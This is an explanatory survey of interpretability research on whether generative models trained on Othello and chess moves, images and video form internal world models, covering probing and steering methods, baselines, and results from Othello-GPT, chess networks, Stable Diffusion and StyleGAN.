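# World models that emerge in generative models trained on games, images and video

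## What a world model inside a network is, and how researchers test for one

A generative model is a neural network that learns to produce data resembling a set of examples, such as the next move in a game, a photograph of a street, or the next second of a video. A network trained on lists of Othello moves gets no description of the board, and an image generator trained on photographs gets no depth measurements. Such a network could succeed by learning surface patterns, which are regularities in the data that hold often enough to give good guesses. Or it could compute the state of whatever produced the data, such as the position of every disc on the board, and predict from that. An internal representation of the state that the network uses in this way is a world model.

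Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, asked whether a small network that had seen only Othello moves had a world model. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, asked whether Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, just memorises correlations between pixels and words or has some underlying model of cars, roads and how they are usually arranged.

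Good output does not prove that a network contains a world model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes a hypothetical program that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves so far in a table. The program never errs, but it would be odd to say it has a model of the game. Realistic images are not proof either. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) presents GameNGen, a network that imitates the video game DOOM. Ten people who saw short clips of the game and the imitation side by side picked out the real game 58 to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. This test measures how the frames look over a few seconds, so it leaves open whether anything inside the network keeps count of the ammunition.

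Bad output is also weak evidence that a network lacks a world model. A video generator that draws an impossible bounce may still represent the ball's speed and go wrong at a later stage. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* that such failures may come from the mix of training videos, since nobody trained these generators specifically to get physics right.

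The term "world model" has other uses, which cause much confusion. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of system. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team of the Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) also finds no consensus, and separates a sense centred on understanding the present situation from one centred on generating possible futures. A system that generates the next frames of a game or scene in response to actions is a learned simulator, whatever its makers call it, and may or may not contain a world model in the sense used here.

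### The kinds of network

The evidence comes from four kinds of network. The first, a next-move transformer, reads a game as a list of moves and outputs a probability for each possible next move. It turns each move into a list of numbers, often several hundred long, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the numbers for each move using those of the moves before it. Activations are the numbers that any network computes at its layers while processing an input.

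A diffusion model generates an image or video by removing noise. In training, the network learns to predict the noise that was added to a real image. To generate, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. Each step implies an estimate of the finished picture, called the clean-sample estimate. Most diffusion models work on a latent, a compressed version of the picture stored as a much smaller grid of numbers, instead of on pixels. A separate network, the autoencoder, converts pictures to latents and back. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses each block of 8 by 8 pixels into four numbers. In the video systems that Kneifl and colleagues studied, the autoencoders also compress about four frames into one, so a single latent frame can contain some information about motion before the diffusion model processes it.

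A video encoder outputs activations rather than viewable images or video. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes an encoder trained on videos with some patches hidden. A predictor uses the encoder's activations for the visible patches to predict activations for the hidden ones. The targets come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, to guard against a collapse in which every video gets the same representation. Other researchers then use the encoder's activations for their own tasks.

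GameNGen is a learned simulator of DOOM. It predicts the next frame from the last 64 frames and key presses, a little over three seconds of play, then adds the predicted frame to the input for the one after. It was trained on recordings of a separate program learning to play the game.

For most image and video generators, "non-language" is a matter of degree, because they learn from pictures with captions. In Stable Diffusion, an encoding of the prompt enters the image network at many layers. GameNGen began as a copy of Stable Diffusion, and although Valevski and colleagues replaced the text input with key presses, captions had already shaped the starting weights. In their experiments on video generators, Kneifl and colleagues supplied an empty prompt and the true first frame, so that the text could not reveal where the ball was going. This does not remove the influence of captions during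 training. An Othello network trained only on moves does not have this problem.

### A definition, and the cases it excludes

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model by comparing two routes from the world to a simplified description of it. Let w be the state of the world. An observation process α, such as a camera, turns w into data. The first layers of the network, f₁, turn the data into activations, and the remaining layers turn the activations into an output. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g reads from them the same simplified state that another simple function φ gives directly from the world:

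g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the data are camera images, and the simplified state is the robot's position on a floor plan. A person could find that position with a tape measure, and φ stands for this step from the world to the simplified state. If a simple calculation on the network's activations gives the same position as the tape measure wherever the robot goes, the activations contain a model of the room.

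Both functions must come from a class of simple functions chosen beforehand, or anything would satisfy the definition. If g could be any function, it could contain an entire vision system, and the result would describe g rather than the network. Researchers usually choose a weighted sum for g. When the world has no simple mathematical form, the definition allows φ to be any description that a person can follow.

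The definition also distinguishes the world from the data. In a 2017 experiment, a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews turned out to have a single neuron that tracked whether the review was favourable. The data were the characters, and the relevant part of the world was the reviewer's opinion, which caused them.

A representation can satisfy the equation for trivial reasons, so the definition adds conditions. The world model must be *learned*, meaning that no function as simple as g could read the same state directly from the data. A theorem Floris Takens published in 1980 implies that, for a system whose state consists of n numbers, 2n + 1 successive observations of one quantity will generally contain the whole state, up to a smooth change of coordinates. Without this condition, a network that merely passed such observations along would seem to have learned a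 world model.

The representation must also be *emergent*, which here means that no simple function can compute the state from the network's output, not that the representation appears suddenly. A network that labels reviews as favourable has to represent favourability to give its answer, so that representation is not emergent.

To meet the *causal* condition, the simplified state must determine some aspect of the output through the layers that follow the activations. The experimenters on the review network showed this by fixing the neuron at one value, which produced favourable text, and then at another, which produced unfavourable text. The neuron did not determine the next letter, whereas a causally complete world model would determine the whole output. The authors think such a model is feasible for synthetic tasks but unlikely in a system like ChatGPT. A world model can also be *local*,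 holding in some situations but not others, and they suspect that general-purpose systems have only local ones.

These criteria are deliberately weak. They cover the current state but not how actions change it, so a network could meet them without simulating anything. Real networks satisfy the equation only roughly, so a network may contain a world model and still use crude rules of thumb for part of its behaviour. If a representation meets every condition except the causal one, researchers can read it, but the network may not use it.

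### Probes, and a worked example

Researchers look for g with a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method as it developed in research on language. Researchers freeze a trained network, run it on inputs for which they know the true value of the quantity, and record the activations at one layer. They fit the probe on some of these recordings and test it on the rest. Kneifl and colleagues, for instance, rendered 200 videos for each type of motion in a physics simulator, which gave them the exact speed of every ball. They kept all frames of the test videos out of the fitting.

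For a quantity such as speed, the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − (the probe's squared error) / (the squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. A poor probe can score below 0 on new data.

A linear probe uses only a weighted sum. Take a layer with three activations, and suppose that a linear probe for a ball's horizontal position, in centimetres, has the weights w = (1, 2, 2). On some frame the activations are h = (3, 1, 2). The probe's reading is then

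1×3 + 2×1 + 2×2 = 9 cm.

Suppose an experimenter wants it to read 18. Adding 9 to the first activation would do, but the smallest sufficient change runs along the weights themselves. The squared length of w is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, and the change is

(18 − 9)/9 × (1, 2, 2) = (1, 2, 2).

The new activations are (4, 3, 4), and the reading is 4 + 6 + 8 = 18. This change has length 3, whereas altering only the first activation would require a change of length 9. No shorter change can reach 18, because w has length 3, so a step of length d can raise the reading by at most 3d. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) extends this calculation to several quantities at once. Changing activations along a probe's direction to see whether the output changes accordingly is called steering.

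This calculation doesn't involve the later layers. A fourth activation could also hold the position, so that h = (3, 1, 2, 9), and the later layers could draw the ball at the position stored in that activation. A probe with weights (1, 2, 2, 0) would fit the data perfectly, because the two copies of the position agree on every ordinary frame. Steering along the probe's weights would change h to (4, 3, 4, 9), which raises the probe's output to 18 but leaves the ball at 9.

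*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the simplest case of the problem, in which a quantity y is stored as the pair (y, y), and the probe reads one copy while the network may use the other. Something similar happens in real networks, though not necessarily because of a spare copy. In a simulated world of moving discs, Brodjian and colleagues changed the activations until the probe gave exactly the position they wanted, but the predicted frame did not change.

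### Four tests, and what would fake a pass

Researchers can test whether a quantity can be decoded from the network, whether the network uses it, whether it can be edited, and whether the result transfers to new scenes. Each test is harder than the last, but passing a later one doesn't guarantee passing the earlier ones, because a probe may transfer well while reading something the network ignores.

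A quantity is decodable if a probe reads it from the activations better than suitable baselines can. The choice of baseline matters because the probe may have learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in a vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it from the activations of a language network. The random labels carry no grammatical information, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The nonlinear probe's success is therefore weak evidence about the network, which is one reason to prefer linear probes. In a simpler baseline, called shuffled-label, researchers reassign the true values among the examples at random and refit the probe. When Kneifl and colleagues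 did this with their videos, the probes failed as expected, with a mean R² of −0.056.

An untrained network is another useful baseline, because its random weights preserve information about the input and a probe can recover some of it. In the Othello experiments of Li and colleagues, always guessing "empty" is wrong for 47% of squares, while a linear probe on an untrained network is wrong for only 27 to 29%. Researchers can credit training only if a probe on the trained network makes fewer errors than one on the untrained network.

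The information may also have been in the input already. The raw-input baseline tests the "learned" condition directly by fitting the same sort of probe to whatever the network receives. For a video generator, this is the noisy compressed latent, together with any clean first frame. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) applies a stricter test, in which the activations must reveal something beyond the model's own clean-sample estimate, its current draft of the finished motion. If speed can be measured just as well from that estimate, the probe has found no hidden knowledge. Even with these baselines, correlated quantities are hard to separate. Momentum and kinetic energy had a correlation of 0.85 in the videos of Kneifl and colleagues, so a probe for one may partly be measuring the other.

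A probe can decode a quantity that the network doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that networks can contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports an attempt to produce this effect deliberately in networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks were trained on control data in which every example had the same value of a grammatical property, such as tense, so the property was useless for the task. Probes decoded the property from these networks about as well as from networks with ordinary training.

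To show that a network uses a quantity, researchers have to intervene, by steering or deleting a direction in its activations, and watch the output. This test can also give a false positive, because a forceful intervention may disrupt other information and change the output for reasons unrelated to the quantity, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore scores interventions on completeness, how fully they change their target, and selectivity, how far they leave other properties alone.

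Another problem with deletion is that it can lower a network's accuracy without removing the information being tested. Jiang worked with small networks that track things like the depth of nested brackets. One of them lost close to a third of its accuracy when the probe's direction was deleted, but a new probe, fitted to the altered activations, read the depth as well as before. The drop therefore didn't show whether the network needed that information. Jiang then deleted direction after direction until no linear probe beat chance. Two pretrained networks lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy in relative terms, against under 3% when the same number of random directions were deleted. This is much better evidence of use, though it covers only information that a linear probe can find.

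Steering experiments can include a control. Kneifl and colleagues took generated videos in which a ball would roll left and pushed the activations along the probe's "right" direction. A change in the ball's course is evidence that the steering worked as intended only if a push along the "left" direction leaves the course unchanged.

A state is editable if changing it inside the model makes the next prediction follow from the new state. Brodjian and colleagues test this by moving a disc in the true simulator, computing the correct next frame, and checking whether the edited network predicts that frame, both where it should change and where it should not. This is stricter than checking that a ball goes right instead of left. But an edit can succeed without any world model. The researchers also fitted a map straight from the simulator's state to the activations and wrote its result into the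 network. This worked for the discs, apparently because the map supplied a half-finished picture of the next frame, which the remaining layers completed. The network may never have represented the discs' positions. Their explanation relies on causal states, the smallest summaries of the past that still allow the best possible prediction.

Transfer means that a probe or a prediction still works on scenes unlike those used for fitting. Testing for it helps catch probes that rely on visual quirks of the original scenes, but the test is easy to pass if the new scenes hardly differ. Kneifl and colleagues changed the floor, swapped the ball for a soda can, moved the camera and added more balls. They also applied a small correction to each probe's reading, using one multiplier and one offset fitted on ten videos of the new scene. The correction doesn't change the probe's direction, so a good score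 afterwards shows that the direction carries over. But the uncorrected reading may be far off, so using the probe in an unfamiliar setting would first require labelled examples from that setting.

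## Othello and chess: models trained only on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Four discs fill the centre at the start, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. The player then flips the trapped discs to that colour. A player who cannot do this passes. When neither can move, the one with more discs wins. A single move can change colours on the far side of the board, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some calculation.

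Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues' network, receives only the list of moves. Its vocabulary has 60 entries, one for each square except the four in the centre. The input doesn't show that C4 lies next to C5, who made each move or which discs turned over. The researchers trained one eight-layer network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from a collection of about 140,000 played by people, mostly in championships. On games held back from training, the first network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second network's 5.17%, against 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that opened at C5, a quarter of the game tree.

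### Reading the board and flipping a disc

Li and colleagues fitted a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes on the network trained on random games misread 20 to 23% of squares, not far below the 27 to 29% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes misread only 1.7% at the best layer. They misread 25 to 26% on the untrained network, so the probes alone could not account for the low error rate. On the network trained on championship games, the nonlinear probes' lowest error rate was 9.4%.

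The researchers tested whether the network uses this board by flipping single discs in it and checking which moves the network then predicted. In their version of the game, Black begins on D4 and E5, and White on D5 and E4. If Black opens with C5, this traps the disc on D5 and turns it black, and White can then play C4, C6 or E6. If an experimenter sets D5 back to white inside the network and leaves the list of moves unchanged, C6 no longer traps anything, while B5, D3 and F5 become legal. A network that predicts from an internal board should therefore drop C6 and add the other three. No real game reaches this altered board, because Black's move must have turned D5 over, so the network cannot have learned the answer from a game that included it.

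To flip a disc, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output changed to the new colour. The next layer tended to restore the old colour, so they repeated the adjustment at every layer from the fourth to the last. To score a flip, they took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. The adjustments cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 positions that a real game could reach, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over 1,000 that no game could reach.

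### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Because linear probes had failed, the network seemed to store the board in some nonlinear form. Nanda doubted this in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, since a network's layers do much of their computation with weighted sums. The clue was a neuron that responded to white on D1 with black on E2 at odd moves, and to the opposite colours at even moves. This makes sense if the network labels each disc "mine" or "yours" from the perspective of the player about to move. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and with these labels one rule covers both: an empty square is legal if a line of "yours" discs leads from it to a "mine" disc.

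In the game above, White could reply to C5 with C4, which traps D4 and turns it white. Four squares then look like this under the two labellings:

| Square | Colour after Black's C5 | Label with White to move | Colour after White's C4 | Label with Black to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | black | yours | white | yours |
| D5 | black | yours | black | mine |
| E4 | white | mine | white | yours |
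| E5 | black | yours | black | mine |

The disc on D5 stays black as its label changes from "yours" to "mine", and the disc on D4 changes colour but keeps its label. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then t × m, where +1 means black and −1 means white. For D5 this gives (−1)(−1) = +1 after the first move and (+1)(+1) = +1 after the second, so the disc is black both times.

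A linear probe cannot compute this product, even if the activations contain both numbers. It can only form a weighted sum, at + bm + k, which would have to be positive for black and negative for white. The square is black when t and m are both +1 or both −1, and adding the inequalities for those two cases gives 2k > 0. It is white when t and m differ, and adding the inequalities for those cases gives 2k < 0, so no choice of a, b and k works. A nonlinear probe can combine the two numbers, which is what Nanda thinks the original probes did. Linear probes fitted only to odd moves or only to even moves avoid the problem, and Nanda found that they worked almost perfectly.

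In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) compared two kinds of linear probe. Probes that classified each square as black, white or empty levelled off near 75% accuracy. A probe would score about the same by recognising the empty squares, some 53% of the total, and guessing the colour of the rest. Probes that classified each square as mine, yours or empty reached 99.6%.

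The new labels also made editing simpler. The researchers added a single direction, such as the one for "D5 is mine", to the activations at each layer, whereas the older method made many small adjustments. This cut the average error for flipped discs from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the older method's 0.12. For erased discs, the error fell from 2.73 to 0.02. The network therefore uses the information along the probes' directions, or something correlated with it.

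The Othello model does not always need to work out the whole board before it finds the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, all the legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete, correct board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal, so a cruder calculation may be enough. Yet edits to the model's internal board after move 30 still cut errors from 1.99 to 0.11, which suggests that the model uses both the board and some shortcuts.

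### A readable board that edits cannot reach

Depth affects whether a network uses the board state it represents. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained networks with one to eight layers. The one-layer network still chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe recovered the board state from it about as accurately as from the first layer of the eight-layer network, where accuracy was 91%.

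For their edits, the researchers took an unfinished game with two possible next moves. They gave the network one move, then changed the activations at a single layer to match the board the other move would have produced. If the network used that board, its predictions should have become more like those it made after the other move. The edits had no effect in the one-layer networks, but a four-layer network responded much like the eight-layer one.

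A one-layer network has no later layer to compute legal moves from an edited board, which may fully explain the result. The same explanation fits the eight-layer network, where edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, even though probes were close to their most accurate there. The network has probably already used the board by then, so the best layer for reading a state can be a poor place to change it. Hazineh and colleagues also found that edits had less effect late in the game, whereas Nanda and colleagues, who edited every layer at once, did not.

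The ability to produce legal Othello moves doesn't depend on one architecture. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language-model designs on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, every design had an illegal-move rate below 0.1%. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to 3–6%. Prior training on language did not help much, and with small numbers of games it often made the results worse.

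Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map that would align one network's final-layer activations with another's. The aligned activations had cosine similarities of 69 to 97%, where 100% means they point in identical directions. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a board than the earlier probes, but it is weaker in one important respect, because comparing networks with each other does not test whether any of them uses a board. The aligned networks had also seen only 20,000 games each. On random games, such networks still predicted an illegal move roughly a quarter to a third of the time, so networks can evidently become similar well before they track the game accurately.

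### One board or many local rules

Edits show that the network uses a board, but not how it computes it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report from a research training programme, proposes that the network uses many rules that each cover a small part of the board, rather than one compact method. One rule, in the first two layers, applies when a player has just moved at A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is wrong if B4 or C4 already belonged to the other player, and later layers correct the mistake.

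The researchers found similar rules for choosing moves. They counted 1,036 local patterns that can make a move legal, such as an empty square followed by one opposing disc and then one of the player's own. Individual neurons in three of the later layers detected about three-quarters of these patterns almost perfectly.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict each neuron's activation. In one layer, the trees predicted the activations of 913 of 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. Replacing such neurons with their trees left the network's predictions largely intact, whereas removing the neurons sharply reduced its accuracy.

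The researchers also tested more precisely whether each neuron does what its tree describes. For every square, they switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes the square legal, then compared positions containing that pattern (matching cases) with positions where a different pattern made the square legal (control cases). Outside the central 4-by-4 area, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of matching cases and 0.8% of control cases. The average fall in probability was only twice as large in matching cases, at 6.2 percentage points against 3.1. This suggests that the neurons do implement these rules, but other parts of the network must perform some of the same computation.

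The evidence still fits a single board, with a common record of each square that many local rules help to compute and many others use. The rules for choosing moves depend on the state of the board, since the trees test which squares are mine, yours or empty. Singh and colleagues got similar results when they fed the trees the readings of linear probes instead of the true board. The editing experiments also support a common record. In the worked example, changing D5 should affect four moves at once. If the neurons for each move kept a separate record of D5, a push along one direction would probably change some of those moves and miss others. In practice, edits left about 0.1 errors on average.

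How OthelloGPT computes its internal record of the board is less well understood. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025), based on a bachelor's thesis, describes how parts of the network copy each disc's colour forward from earlier moves, giving extra weight to moves at which the disc turned over. The same project tried to explain how the network computes which discs turn over by matching neurons to simple rules. To test this, it kept only the neurons whose rules applied to a given move and replaced the activations of the others with their averages. In most layers this worked no better than replacing the activations of all the neurons. The author calls this mild evidence against the idea that the neurons follow simple local rules, but warns that the test covered a narrow set of rules and that the code may have contained a bug.

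Commenters on the 2024 report pointed out that an eight-layer network cannot carry out up to 60 board updates in sequence, as an ordinary program can. It has to do much of the work in parallel, and even a correct parallel method for adding two numbers looks like a mass of small, separate checks. A good method in such a network may therefore consist of local rules. Othello-GPT still has a world model as defined here, because the definition concerns the state and not how the network computes it. But a network that relies on local rules may fail in rare positions where those rules work badly, and the 2024 report suggests this as a source of the remaining illegal moves.

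### Two sets of rules in one network

A network that learns two games might keep a separate board for each. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on equal mixtures of ordinary Othello and one of three variants. In the first, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line turn over; in the second, trapped discs disappear; and the third keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

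Probes fitted on one game could edit the board of another almost as effectively as that game's own probes, even for the variant with disappearing discs, where the two sets of probe directions were only moderately similar. The network also learned the same board when the names were scrambled, although the directions at first looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. After a rotation, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. A single rotation also converted the network's activations for ordinary games into ones that produced the right moves under the scrambled names, at every layer except the last.

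Many opening sequences are legal in both ordinary Othello and the variant that turns over only the outermost discs, but they lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced the network's choice between the two games to a few components in its fourth and fifth layers. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games, 48% normally went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Steering these components in one direction raised that share to 68%, and steering them in the other cut it to 1%. Steering a similar component nearby made no difference.

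The network did not always track both possible boards. Random games with disappearing discs soon include a move that ordinary Othello forbids, so long sequences that are legal in both games hardly ever come from the variant. On these sequences, the probe for the ordinary board was about 99% accurate and the probe for the variant's board only 67%, so the network had largely stopped tracking the much less likely game. The experiments cover pairs of games in one small architecture, so they do not show what happens when a network has to track many sets of rules.

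### Chess: the board

Random games are artificial, but linear probes and edits had worked poorly on the Othello network trained on human games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tested whether the problem was too few games. He trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million games that people had played on the website Lichess, more than a hundred times as many as the Othello network had been trained on. The networks read each game as text, one character at a time, and predicted the next character. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, rated about 1300.

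A chess square has 13 possible states, since it can be empty or hold one of six types of piece in either colour. Linear probes identified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network, compared with 75% in an untrained one. As in Othello, accuracy was highest with separate probes for White's and Black's moves, which is equivalent to labelling pieces as "mine" or "yours".

To test whether the network used this board, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Without the edit, only 41% of the larger network's moves were legal on the board with the piece missing, mostly because it kept moving that piece. With the edit, 92% were legal. The edited network also began to move other pieces onto the vacated square, as if it were empty, and the share of its moves that were legal on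 the original board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%. This suggests that the edit did more than discourage one move, although discouraging that move could account for part of the improvement. The edits were less clean than those in Othello, and in one example they blurred the network's record of neighbouring pawns.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, provide the main evidence against chess networks having a dependable internal model of the board. They trained 24 networks on different sets of games and with different training methods. They then tested each network against an opponent that played only legal moves, choosing those most likely to draw an illegal reply. All 24 networks made at least one illegal move. Against the 12 trained on random games, the opponent forced an illegal move in at least 97% of games.

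That figure counts whole games, so it is stricter than the share of legal moves. A network that makes a legal move 99.8% of the time would still make at least one illegal move in about 11% of games if it played 60 moves per game and its errors were independent. Even so, the opponent's success shows that these networks track the board reliably only in some positions.

Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that in most of their networks the board that a probe reads plays no causal role in choosing the next move. One of their opponents chose moves that made the probe's reading as wrong as possible, but against the networks trained on random games it forced illegal moves less often than an opponent that moved at random. However, their probes read only the last layer. Hazineh and colleagues found that edits to the last layers of an Othello network have no effect even when the middle layers use the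 board, and Karvonen's board probes worked best in the middle to late layers. Balogh and Jelasity's result is good evidence against using last-layer probes to predict a network's mistakes, but it does not rule out that earlier layers use the board.

### Chess: the players' skill

In human games, weak and strong players may choose different moves in the same position, so an estimate of skill would help a network predict the next character. The text that Karvonen's networks read contains no ratings, but a linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for an untrained network. The baseline is high, so simple features of the text already provide considerable information about skill. The skill probe was most accurate at the last layer, later than the board probes, and Karvonen suggests that the network uses the skill estimate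 to help select among candidate moves near the end of the computation.

Karvonen then averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players and, separately, from 2,000 games by weak players, and used the difference between the two averages as a steering direction. The table shows the networks' percentage scores against Stockfish at its weakest setting, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
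|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The drops in score are less informative than the gains. More than 98% of the network's moves remained legal, but many kinds of damage would still make a network play worse. Damage would not raise a score from 16.7% to 43.2%. A direction taken from the skill probe itself raised the score almost as much, to 42.2%.

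Karvonen's explanation for the large gain is that 20 random moves look like weak play, so the network goes on to predict weak moves. The skill probe supports this, as it classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. The gain from a normal start was small, perhaps because the average rating in the training games, 1690, was already above the level the networks could play at.

This is the clearest evidence in the board-game work that a network represents an agent. The network infers a property of the players that is not given in the text, and changing the representation changes how well the network plays. The representation may be closer to the quality of the play so far than to a lasting trait of a person, since the probe also gives a confident reading for random moves, which no player chose.

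Skill is also very different from goals or beliefs, and ordinary chess records are a poor place to look for representations of those. Nearly every player is trying to win, so a network gains little by representing what a particular player wants. Both players can see the whole board, so their beliefs about the pieces' locations are almost always correct.

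## Image and video generators: depth and three-dimensional shape

Researchers can compute the true state of a board game from the list of moves, but they can't measure depth in a generated picture because the scene never existed. Instead, they give the finished picture to a separate network built to estimate depth from photographs, and treat its estimate as the label. Most of the scores below therefore measure agreement with such a network, including its mistakes.

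### Depth inside Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures with version 1 of Stable Diffusion, whose training included no depth measurements. They discarded pictures that were offensive, badly distorted, without depth (such as flat comic art) or without an identifiable main object, which left 617. A network called MiDaS estimated how near each point was, on a relative scale rather than in metres. Another network, TRACER, outlined the main object, separating foreground from background. The researchers fitted probes on 246 pictures and tested them on the other 371.

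Stable Diffusion's activations form a grid over the picture. The probe applies the same weighted sum to the activations in every cell, which gives a coarse depth map. The researchers enlarged this map to compare it with the label. Because every cell shares the same weights, the probe has little capacity to memorise typical layouts. The researchers fitted a separate probe for each of 16 layers at each of 15 denoising steps.

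They scored the foreground probes with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not overlap. At the last step, probes on the second half of the network averaged 0.85, while the best probe on an untrained network reached 0.30. The depth probes had a root-mean-square error of 0.47, compared with 0.95 at best for the untrained network.

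The autoencoder could have supplied this information, since Stable Diffusion works on its compressed latents. Chen and colleagues therefore probed a layer of the autoencoder as well:

| Denoising step | Network probed | Foreground (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (error, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Diffusion network | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 5 | Autoencoder | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| 15 | Diffusion network | 0.85 | 0.47 |
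| 15 | Autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.84 |

By the end, the outline of the main object is fairly easy to read from the autoencoder, but depth is not. The diffusion network must therefore compute depth, or at least convert it into a form that can be recovered with a weighted sum.

The probes gained most of their accuracy in the first five steps. In one example, the outline of the main object was readable at step 2, when the picture still looked like noise. In another, the probe showed the layout of a hotel room at step 5, while MiDaS could not recover any layout from the partly denoised picture until step 11. This comparison favors the probe. MiDaS was trained on clean photographs, so it may fail on a noisy picture even where the layout is still recoverable. Chen and colleagues also gave MiDaS the noisy picture that enters the next step rather than the network's estimate of the clean picture, which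 might already show a blurred version of the room at step 5. The result is good evidence that the layout is set early, but not that the network holds depth information missing from that estimate.

To find out whether the network uses these representations, the researchers tried to move the main object. They shifted its outline by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in a picture 512 pixels wide. They generated the picture again from the same prompt and starting noise, adjusting the activations only during the first five steps so that the probe gave the shifted outline. Over about 1,850 attempts, the main object in the new picture overlapped the shifted outline with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original picture. Shifting the whole depth map in the same way, over the first three steps, reduced the median depth error to 0.63, from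 1.02 for the original pictures. Edits late in denoising could not move the object effectively, much as edits to the last layers of an Othello network come too late to matter.

These edits show that the activations control the layout of the picture. They reveal less about depth, because both edits slide something across the picture, and a network that recorded only where each thing appears, without distances, could produce the same results. In a more direct test, the researchers added the depth map of a second object and set it farther and farther away. An object appeared in the right place and seemed more distant as its depth increased, in some pictures because it was blurred and in one because it was smaller. But the researchers had already shrunk the object in the depth map to keep the perspective right. They also made these edits by hand and didn't score them, so the evidence that Stable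 Diffusion uses distance itself is limited to a few examples.

### StyleGAN: a generator trained without captions

Captions might teach a generator something about depth, since they mention backgrounds and objects in front of other objects. StyleGAN, an older type of image generator, trains without captions, so researchers can use it to test whether a generator needs them to learn about depth. It is trained in competition with a second network that tries to distinguish its pictures from real ones. *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem, 2023) studies a version that generates images of bedrooms.

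StyleGAN turns random numbers into a code w, which controls every layer of a second stage that draws the picture G(w). Researchers searched for a single offset d such that, for every w, G(w + d) is the depth map of the bedroom G(w). They generated about 2,000 bedrooms, labelled them with the depth network ZoeDepth, and adjusted d until the outputs matched the labels, leaving StyleGAN's weights unchanged. About 200 bedrooms were often enough. Since d is the same for every bedroom, the layout of each one must come from w and the unaltered network.

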